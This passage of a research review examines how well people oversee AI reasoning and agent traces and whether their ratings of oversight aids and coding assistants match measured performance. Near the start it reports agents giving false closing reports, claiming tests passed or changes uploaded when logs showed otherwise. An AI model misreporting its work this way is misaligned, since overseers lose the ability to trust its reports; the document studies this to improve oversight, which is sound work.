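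How much unfaithful reasoning matters depends on the overseer's job. A rater who only has to decide whether C is right can check the four steps, just as a teacher can check a proof without knowing how the student came up with it. But the steps would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model flatters its users. Experiments that plant mistakes in reasoning text and ask people to find them test how well people do the rater's job, so they can't show whether people would notice unfaithful reasoning.

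Agents are easier to check in this respect because an overseer can compare the closing report with the automatic log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained only searches through the test files. Another agent reported uploading its changes, but its log contained no upload command.

More generally, agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps, and the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. The measure is crude, since it sorts all actions into six types and the median report made only four claims. Still, a programmer who checks the report against the plan may be reassured that they match, even when the log contradicts the report.

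### Flawed reasoning about moral scenarios

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in the reasoning text itself. Each of 800 American crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the dataset the scenarios came from.

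The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors. In most cases they then introduced an error by removing a necessary step (an omission), making one step conflict with another (a contradiction), or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description (a hallucination). Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

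| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

If the 15.5% counts as the false-alarm rate, d' is about 0.7 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for hallucinations. To spot an omission, a reader has to notice that a step is missing, without a contradictory statement to point to. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, in which case not flagging it was not really a failure.

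Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82) and negatively with reporting an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues read this as showing that trust depends mainly on whether people like the verdict. The negative correlation is weak evidence for that, because good calibration would also produce some of it. Finding an error should lower a reader's trust, and if every reader had caught every error and lowered their trust accordingly, the correlation would have been even more negative. The trust question also asked about the system's judgments, so people could be expected to consider the judgment in front of them.

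People who caught an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12, almost the same as people who read reasoning without errors. A trust rating therefore gives some information about what a reader noticed, but none about the errors the reader overlooked, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to know about.

The verdict strongly affected what people reported. When the reasoning was clean, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the dataset's label and 27% if it didn't. When the reasoning contained a contradiction, the figures were 55% and 82%. Mismatched verdicts seem to have made people more suspicious without making them more discerning. False alarms rose along with hits, and d', a measure of how well people distinguished flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, was lower with mismatched verdicts (about 1.5 instead of 1.9 for contradictions,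 and 0.6 instead of 1.3 for omissions). The drop in d' is uncertain, since the 4% probably represents only about four people.

Park and colleagues suggest that when the user and the model disagree, someone should check the reasoning more closely. Judging by these figures, such checks would probably add mostly false alarms unless they were more careful than the participants' own reading.

### Confident wording

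The same experiment varied the tone of the reasoning. Some participants read hedged wording such as "might" and "possibly", some read neutral wording, and others read confident wording such as "it is evident that". People reported errors 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Tone had no significant effect on trust, which averaged 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively.

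A trust questionnaire would not have revealed a problem with any of the three versions. But it isn't clear that confident wording made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The averages for the three tones are well below the roughly 58% expected from flawed reasoning alone, so they appear to include clean reasoning too. If confident wording also reduced false alarms, part of the drop came from people being more reluctant to object.

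A chain of thought can also become more confident without any new evidence. Chen and colleagues describe a model that, while looking for a baseball player's statistics, gave some figures from memory with the remark "but I'm not sure", then treated them as established facts in later steps. Someone who read only the end of the chain would have missed that remark.

### What AI checkers missed

Park and colleagues also gave the flawed reasoning to six AI models. Like people, the models had trouble catching omissions. They caught 30–68% of omissions, depending on the model, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations.

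The results of AI checking depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, as they had asked people, AI checking caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains. With definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79% of omissions and still flagged 20% of clean chains. When the instructions also stressed missing premises, it caught 90% of omissions, but it flagged half of the clean chains and missed more of the other errors. The definitions raised d' for omissions from about 0.3 to 1.6, and the extra emphasis lowered it to 1.3.

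The human participants did not receive those definitions. Perhaps people would also catch many more omissions if they were told what an omission was, and adding a sentence of instructions would be much easier than building a new display. Omissions would be a good place to start, since they were also the most common error in the models' unaltered reasoning.

### Checking what a web agent did

The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, published in February 2026, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

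In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Together with the agent, they failed in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of aquarium tickets and annual passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed an incorrect log entry that three items were in the cart, although the browser showed only two. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the price of a child's ticket six times because it couldn't find it. Half of the people affected noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

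Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand for a second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, and a "citation" summary described the result in text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the task's requirements, with ticks beside those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family was buying passes without extra guests. The full trace remained available on the same screen.

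| Display | Correct when the agent was wrong | Average time | Rank for preference | Rank for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 390 s | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Citation | 52% | 390 s | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 65% | 525 s | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full trace | not tested alone | not tested alone | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Lower ranks are better. Among the three summaries, participants on average preferred those with which they found more errors. This is encouraging, but each summary came with different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. Participants also disagreed a lot, which the average ranks don't show. Every display was one participant's favourite and another's least favourite.

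When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could imagine following a similar process. The flowchart may have encouraged this mistake by showing a sensible sequence of steps but not how badly the agent had carried them out.

The study is also one of the few to compare what people said about a trace with how they used it. Participants ranked the full trace best for checking because of its detail, but they consulted it only 14 times in about 105 reviews. Eight of those 14 consultations were with the specification, which some participants found hard to connect to what the agent had done.

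### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, so that clicking a requirement took people to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight results, four with this design and four with an ordinary trace. Half the results were wrong.

When people correctly found an error, they took 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one (Hedges' g = −0.65). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). With so few people, either difference could be due to chance.

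The small, four-point gain in accuracy came from accepting more correct results, not from catching more errors. People rejected two correct results with the ordinary trace and none with the new design. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 errors with each design.

The confidence ratings changed more clearly, though they too come from a small number of decisions.

| | Ordinary trace | New design |
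|---|---|---|
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after rightly accepting a result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The rise in the top row corresponds to a g of 0.85. With the ordinary trace, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one. A manager could have used that doubt to choose results for a second check. The new design eliminated this difference in confidence without reducing errors.

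The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A real product might well do the same. Ticks based on an independent check could have a different effect, but this study didn't test them.

### A graph instead of a block of text

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found better agreement between ratings and performance. They asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. One was ordinary text, and the other three were interactive: text that appeared one step at a time, lines resembling computer code, and a graph that linked each quantity to the calculations that used it.

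| Format | Correctly judged the solution | Found the faulty step | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Nine of the ten solutions were faulty, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, more than the average student with the graph. The middle column is better evidence, because general suspicion doesn't help a student name the faulty step. The graph's advantage over ordinary text was larger there, at 19 points. The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, faulty steps and time, probably by mistake, but separate comparisons clearly favour the graph over ordinary text on accuracy and faulty steps. No two formats differed significantly in time.

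Students who used the graph gave the highest ratings for understanding the solution, spotting faulty steps and overall satisfaction. Those who used ordinary text gave the lowest ratings for satisfaction and for wanting to use the format again. A team that chose a format based on the questionnaire would therefore have made a good choice.

The ratings were less helpful for choosing among the three interactive formats. Students found the code-like lines most engaging but rated the interactive text highest for future use, even though it had the lowest accuracy. The differences in accuracy among the formats weren't statistically significant, so it is hard to say the students were wrong.

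High ratings are much weaker evidence of usefulness when nobody has measured performance. Chen and colleagues built a tool that draws a diagram of a chain of thought and marks suspicious steps in red. Sixteen people tried it on two examples and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. In a separate test, the tool's error detector caught 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5 about each step, caught 66% of the faulty steps, and 43% of the steps it flagged were faulty.

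The designers deliberately accepted the false alarms because checking a flagged step takes less work than searching a whole chain for an error the tool missed. This makes sense if people check the flags, but a reviewer could trust a red mark without checking it as easily as a green tick. The study didn't measure whether people caught more errors with the tool than without it.

### What people say they read

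Before building the tool, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. Eight said they inspected the reasoning "sometimes" or "often". Most of the nine were researchers or engineers, and "sometimes" could mean once a day or once a month.

In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who did mainly skimmed it. They relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They put most of their effort into checking the finished code, and one reported reading every line.

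These developers skipped the reasoning partly because they usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. One also said the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and always sounded confident.

Several also treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done. That looks risky, because the figures from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich show that agents drop many planned steps, which makes a plan a poor record of what happened. But agents that ignore their plans may still often produce acceptable work. The same study found that developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when it had departed from its plan.

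Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't always review the agents' actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved some type of agent action, such as running a command or opening a file, without looking closely. The rate among the other developers, 67%, wasn't significantly different. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

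An agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any sign in the finished code, so careful code review doesn't make up for approving the agent's actions without checking them closely. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

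These are self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true rates may well be higher. The 57% who said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed are harder to interpret, because that is what a responsible developer would want to say.

Records of actual behaviour would help, but few are available. Wu and colleagues cite usage data from millions of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reading routine requests and saved their attention for moments when something looked wrong. If so, counting the requests they read would make their oversight look worse than it was.

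Many developers don't want to read more than they do now. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, although 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Others use AI for part of the reading. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers delegate review to agents more than any other kind of supervision, and that some look at the work themselves only after several rounds of agent review.

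### Why ratings sometimes match performance

One likely reason is that people could check the work using what was on the screen in some tasks but not in others. They could do this with the law-school questions. Students could also do it with the mathematics problems, so they could tell whether the graph had helped them find an error. The moral scenarios had no such test. In the web tasks, people could check the agent's arithmetic but, as one participant pointed out, couldn't tell whether its search had been complete. A tidier display can make the visible part of the work easier to check, and people may then feel surer about the part they can't see.

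The choice of comparison also matters. Participants who liked the specification were comparing it with two other summaries, and it may have been the best of the three. The final study compared a version of it with the ordinary trace, a stronger alternative, and people caught the same number of errors with both.

The wording of the question may also have mattered. The earlier participants put the specification well ahead of the full trace when asked which display they preferred (2.08 against 3.00), but put the trace slightly ahead when asked which was best for checking (2.00 against 2.25). The second result is much closer to the tie in the final study. This could be a coincidence, since the groups were tiny and the final design included the trace. Still, asking people which display helps them check takes no more effort than asking which one they like.

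Large differences are also easier for people to notice. The graph beat ordinary text by 12 points in accuracy and 19 in finding the faulty step, and participants also rated it higher. The interactive formats were within five or six points of each other, and participants did not rate them in a consistent order. The effect of confident wording was about as small, and each participant saw only one tone, so nobody could have noticed that more hesitant wording would have made them more critical.

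The studies differ in too many ways to separate these overlapping explanations. A better experiment would test the same displays on errors that people can verify on the screen and errors that require outside information. If ratings predicted performance only for the first kind, a team could trust its reviewers' opinions of a display for checking calculations, but not for checking whether an agent had searched in the right places.

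## Reported and measured help in programming and planning

Most of the experiments so far gave people a few minutes per case. Researchers have tested programming assistants on longer, more realistic work, and have often asked people how much the AI helped. These studies concern help with doing a task, so they measure speed and finished work instead of caught errors. They are still relevant to oversight aids because they compare how much people felt the AI helped with a measured result. Someone who misjudges how much a coding assistant helps may also misjudge how much a confidence score or an agent trace helps.

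### Code that programmers accept

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them computer-science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others each had one of seven models, all long outdated, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

The researchers recorded two behaviors that can be used in place of a questionnaire. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that programmers accept, here by pressing the tab key. The copy rate is the share of chat messages from which they copy code. Companies like these measures because their software can log them for every user.

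| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, compared with no AI | +10 s | −64 s | −78 s |
| Suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat messages copied from | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating (1–10) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The two better models in the table saved time, but only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed.

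CodeLlama-34b came last in ratings, acceptance and copying, yet people who chatted with it finished tasks about 23% faster than those who chatted with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that programmers' preferences did not track their performance. That conclusion depends heavily on CodeLlama-34b. GPT-3.5 came first in every row of the table, and the two CodeLlama models did not differ significantly in acceptance or copying. The clearest mismatch is that people accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions a third as often as GPT-3.5's, though it saved them nearly as much time.

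CodeLlama-34b often ignored the code programmers had already written, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. Programmers who used its suggestions rated their frustration at 13.5 out of 20, compared with 9.6 for those without AI. The model seems to have annoyed programmers enough that they rated it low, but without slowing them down much.

Acceptance rates are also flawed, because programmers often accept a suggestion to see it properly formatted, then delete it. They were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for, so a tool that makes fewer unrequested suggestions could get a higher rate without giving better ones. Mozannar and colleagues therefore also checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. By that measure both CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 did better than CodeLlama-7b, which matches the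 time savings.

A raw acceptance rate is even less informative for oversight, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it scores 100%. Counting how often someone later has to reverse an approval would be closer to the persistence check, though it would miss errors nobody finds.

### Plans that look helpful

In RLHF, raters usually pick the better of two outputs without having to use either. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such choices identify what actually helps. In the study, 126 people answered 300 math and trivia questions with access to a calculator or web search. AI models had written two step-by-step plans for each question, neither of which revealed the answer.

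Two-thirds of the participants first picked the plan they thought would help them more. Everyone then followed one of the two plans, chosen at random. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

A weak plan can look good if skilled people happen to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In simplified form, the chance that person j answers correctly on the first try with question and plan i is:

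P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones. A second equation covers the time people took when they were right. Since both plans belong to the same question, the plan with the lower β was more helpful.

The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the math questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. With 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about eight points, so preferences may help slightly in predicting which plan is more helpful. Because each plan had only eight or nine attempts on average, the researchers must have mislabeled which plan was more helpful for some questions, and these mistakes push the agreement figures towards 50%.

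In a second comparison, which doesn't depend on those labels, people received a plan at random. They were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, which suggests they didn't know which plan suited them personally.

People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. They also liked plans that repeated words from the question on trivia, and plans with repetitive, orderly wording on math. Plans with fewer steps did help more on trivia, but none of the measured features predicted which plans would help on math.

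In one question, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets per game, and people had to work out how many three-pointers she averaged per game. Most people preferred a plan that worked with totals for all 15 games and divided at the end, but only 30% got the right answer with it. Everyone succeeded with the other plan, which started by working out her 23 points per game. Both plans were correct, but the second was easier to carry out, which is hard to see without trying them.

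Balepur and colleagues also tested whether AI could predict which plan would help people. They tried six reward models, GPT-4o as a judge, and a GPT-4o agent that simulated a user by following the plans.

| Predictor | Picked the more helpful plan: math | Picked the more helpful plan: trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Results of the GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
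| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

The reward models were generally better at predicting what people preferred (53% to 67% agreement), as expected from models trained mostly on preferences. They were worse than chance at predicting which plan helped the agent (35% to 43%), so a developer using them to choose that agent's plans would have picked the worse one more often than not.

This is strong evidence against treating a rater's first impression as a measure of help. It is weaker evidence against questionnaires that people fill in after using an aid, because the participants made their choices before using one.

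### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 developers to estimate AI's effect on their work both before and after doing it. The developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude models of the time.

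Across 246 tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even if it was only 2%, their estimate after the study would have been off by 22 percentage points.

The developers judged time fairly well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The trial's main measurement came from developers' own records of how long they had worked, and screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown (25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own figures for the same tasks). So the developers knew how long a task had taken, but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. People have to make the same kind of guess when they are asked whether an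 explanation helped.

The work may have felt faster because it felt easier. One developer said tasks took less effort with AI, although another noticed no difference, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. A tool can be worth having even if it slows the work. But METR had asked specifically about time, so the developers' answer was still wrong, even if greater ease could explain it.

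Self-reports can also be too low. In an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, developers finished a small standard task 56% faster with AI but estimated the gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A team therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

### A trial that people avoided

AI tools improved quickly after that first trial, and METR started a second one in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust its results. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and they contributed more than 800 tasks. The update that METR (2026) published in February gives these estimates, where a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

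| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include no change. The more serious problem is that some developers and tasks are missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

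Even the time records became less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR believes that the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most. This argument relies on the same developers' expectations that had been wrong in the first trial, though people who misjudge the average gain can still be right about which tasks benefit most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers might matter. The estimated overall speedup rose from 6% to about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor large speedups.

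The first trial compared similar work with and without AI, which exposed a mistake that would also have appeared in survey results. The second lost much of that advantage because people had come to depend on the tool, as METR learned by asking them. An experiment with an oversight aid could fail in the same way if the reviewers who rely on the aid most refuse to work without it or hold back their hardest cases. An employer could prevent some of this by assigning the cases itself. METR had let developers choose their own tasks to keep the work realistic, but this also allowed them to leave some out.

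### Speed and value

For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (May 2026), METR returned to self-reports and surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

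Both answers could be true. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time each piece of code takes, and she switches to four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If she divides her time sensibly, the increase in value is between the two. People who think of the work they do now will tend to report the higher figure, especially if AI has led them to take on jobs that weren't worth doing before.

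Counting output doesn't solve this. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

METR had other reasons to doubt the answers. Seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. That knowledge may have made them more accurate or just more cautious, and METR leans weakly towards more accurate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual.

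METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap and can cover many kinds of work, but it suggests prioritizing managers or productivity researchers, whose answers may be less biased than those of individual workers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined employee surveys with performance data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Measured results can also depend heavily on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

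### Comparing two tools

Giving everyone an AI tool is one way to keep people in a trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make a program run faster. Everyone was assigned the same program, so participants could not withhold tasks. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

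A team could compare two oversight aids in the same way, but it wouldn't learn whether either is better than none. In the carbohydrate experiment, for instance, only comparison with the group without AI showed that even the better designs left people worse off when the AI was wrong.

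## Whether overseers can know what helped them

METR's developers misjudged how fast they would have worked without AI, and overseers may be no better at judging how they would have decided without an aid. The argument for discounting overseers' reports of what helped them runs as follows:

1. To say that an aid helped is to claim that one would have judged worse without it.
2. People have little direct access to what drives their judgments.
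3. They therefore infer it from what seems plausible or what felt easy.
4. So their ratings are poor evidence that an aid helped.

Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know their own reasons. But many overseers could not know what helped them even if they knew their reasons perfectly, because they never find out which of their judgments were right.

### Judging what would have happened

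Some people who call an aid helpful mean only that it made the work easier or more pleasant, and they can know that directly. But a team that wants to catch more errors has to ask whether the people using the aid would have missed any errors without it.

People are bad at reporting what changed their political opinions. In *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021), Graham and Coppock told people about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him, 87% of Democrats said less likely, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. But when the study randomly assigned people to read about the accusation or not, reading about it lowered Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats' support.

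The Democrats seem to have used the question to say that they disliked Cornish. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, meaning that people report the level of their attitude instead of the change in it. When people could first say how much they supported a politician or policy, the share who then reported a change fell by 10 percentage points. An overseer may make the same substitution, saying that a clear, well-written explanation helped her when she means that she liked it. She could make this mistake without badly misunderstanding her own mind, so a better question might prevent it in some cases.

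### Crediting the wrong hint

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case that people can be deeply ignorant of what helped them. It describes a 1931 experiment by Maier that closely resembles asking people which aid helped them. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it until they could catch it while holding the other.

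When Maier asked people how they had found the solution, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questions. He also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Everyone who saw the useless hint before the real one said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. On a usefulness questionnaire, they would have rated the useless hint above the real one.

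Nisbett and Wilson found similar mistakes in their own experiments. In one, 86% of readers said a passage about a baby's messy crib made a tragic story more moving, although removing it had no detectable effect. In another, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

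The shoppers may have been right about their reasons, as Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. People tend to look from left to right. Someone who prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the last will end up with the pair on the far right, and her reason will still be quality. Similarly, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one isn't unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

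This defence helps the shoppers more than it helps a designer of oversight aids. An overseer may be right that she rejected an answer because it contained a false date, but not know that the order of the panels led her to look at the date. Her report then leaves the designer without knowing which part of the display helped.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what had influenced them, and they acknowledged that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also thought people could report an influence correctly if it was noticeable and seemed a plausible cause. Their experiments show that sincere reports can be badly wrong, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary work.

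### Inferring weights from decisions

Another line of research measures self-insight, which is how closely people's accounts of their decisions match what drove them. Researchers look at many decisions and work out how much weight a person gave to each cue, meaning each piece of information in front of them. *Determinants of linear judgment* sets out the usual model:

judgment = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

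Each X is a cue, each β is its weight, and ε is the part of the judgment that the cues don't explain. Researchers find the weights that best reproduce the person's judgments, then compare them with the weights the person reports.

Suppose an overseer estimates the chance that each of four AI answers is wrong:

| Answer | Confidence score | Sources | Explanation | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
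| A | High | Listed | Clear | 10% |
| B | High | Missing | Vague | 20% |
| C | Low | Listed | Vague | 50% |
| D | Low | Missing | Clear | 60% |

Her estimates average 55% for answers with a low score and 15% for answers with a high score, so a low score adds 40 percentage points. Missing sources add 10 points (her average is 40% with them missing, 30% with them present). A vague explanation adds nothing, because her average is 35% whether the explanation is vague or clear. The score therefore gets 80% of the total weight, the sources 20% and the explanation none.

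She is then asked to divide 100 points among the things she relied on, and gives 60 to the explanation and 20 to each of the others. The correlation between her reported and inferred weights is −0.69, so she has very poor self-insight. Real studies need many more cases, because nobody is this consistent.

Even correct weights don't fully answer the question in the first premise. Without the confidence score, the overseer might pay more attention to the sources and make much the same estimates. The score would then have a large weight in her estimates, even though removing it would barely change them.

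Early studies of this kind found poor self-insight. Newell and Shanks cite one from 1972 in which 13 professional stockbrokers selected stocks, and their reported and inferred weights correlated at only 0.34. But the method can make people look less self-aware than they are. Judges typically report their weights once, after many decisions, sometimes hundreds, and may confuse how important a cue is in general with how much they used it.

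The invented cases cause problems too. A doctor might treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable warning signs because they usually occur together. If an experiment separates them, she may switch between the two from case to case. She will then report that both were very important, although each has only a moderate calculated weight.

When researchers ask in other ways, people show that they know more about their decisions than they can put into numbers, though not everything. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Harries and colleagues in which family doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts of inferred weights, one of them their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In two earlier studies,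 people also recognized their own inferred weights surprisingly well, but the weights they had reported were almost always worse than the inferred ones at predicting their further judgments.

### Homes and films

The best recent evidence that people know their own reasons is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In three of its five studies, people made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic for the homes. Afterwards, people reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

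Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weights every attribute and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute, and found that most people used at least one shortcut. With these more realistic models, the average correlation between a person's reported and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding everyone who used only one attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

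Experts had not expected this result. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

The other two studies tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider does. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights behind them. Their average correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers probably had some direct knowledge of how they had decided, although they may also have used other knowledge about themselves.

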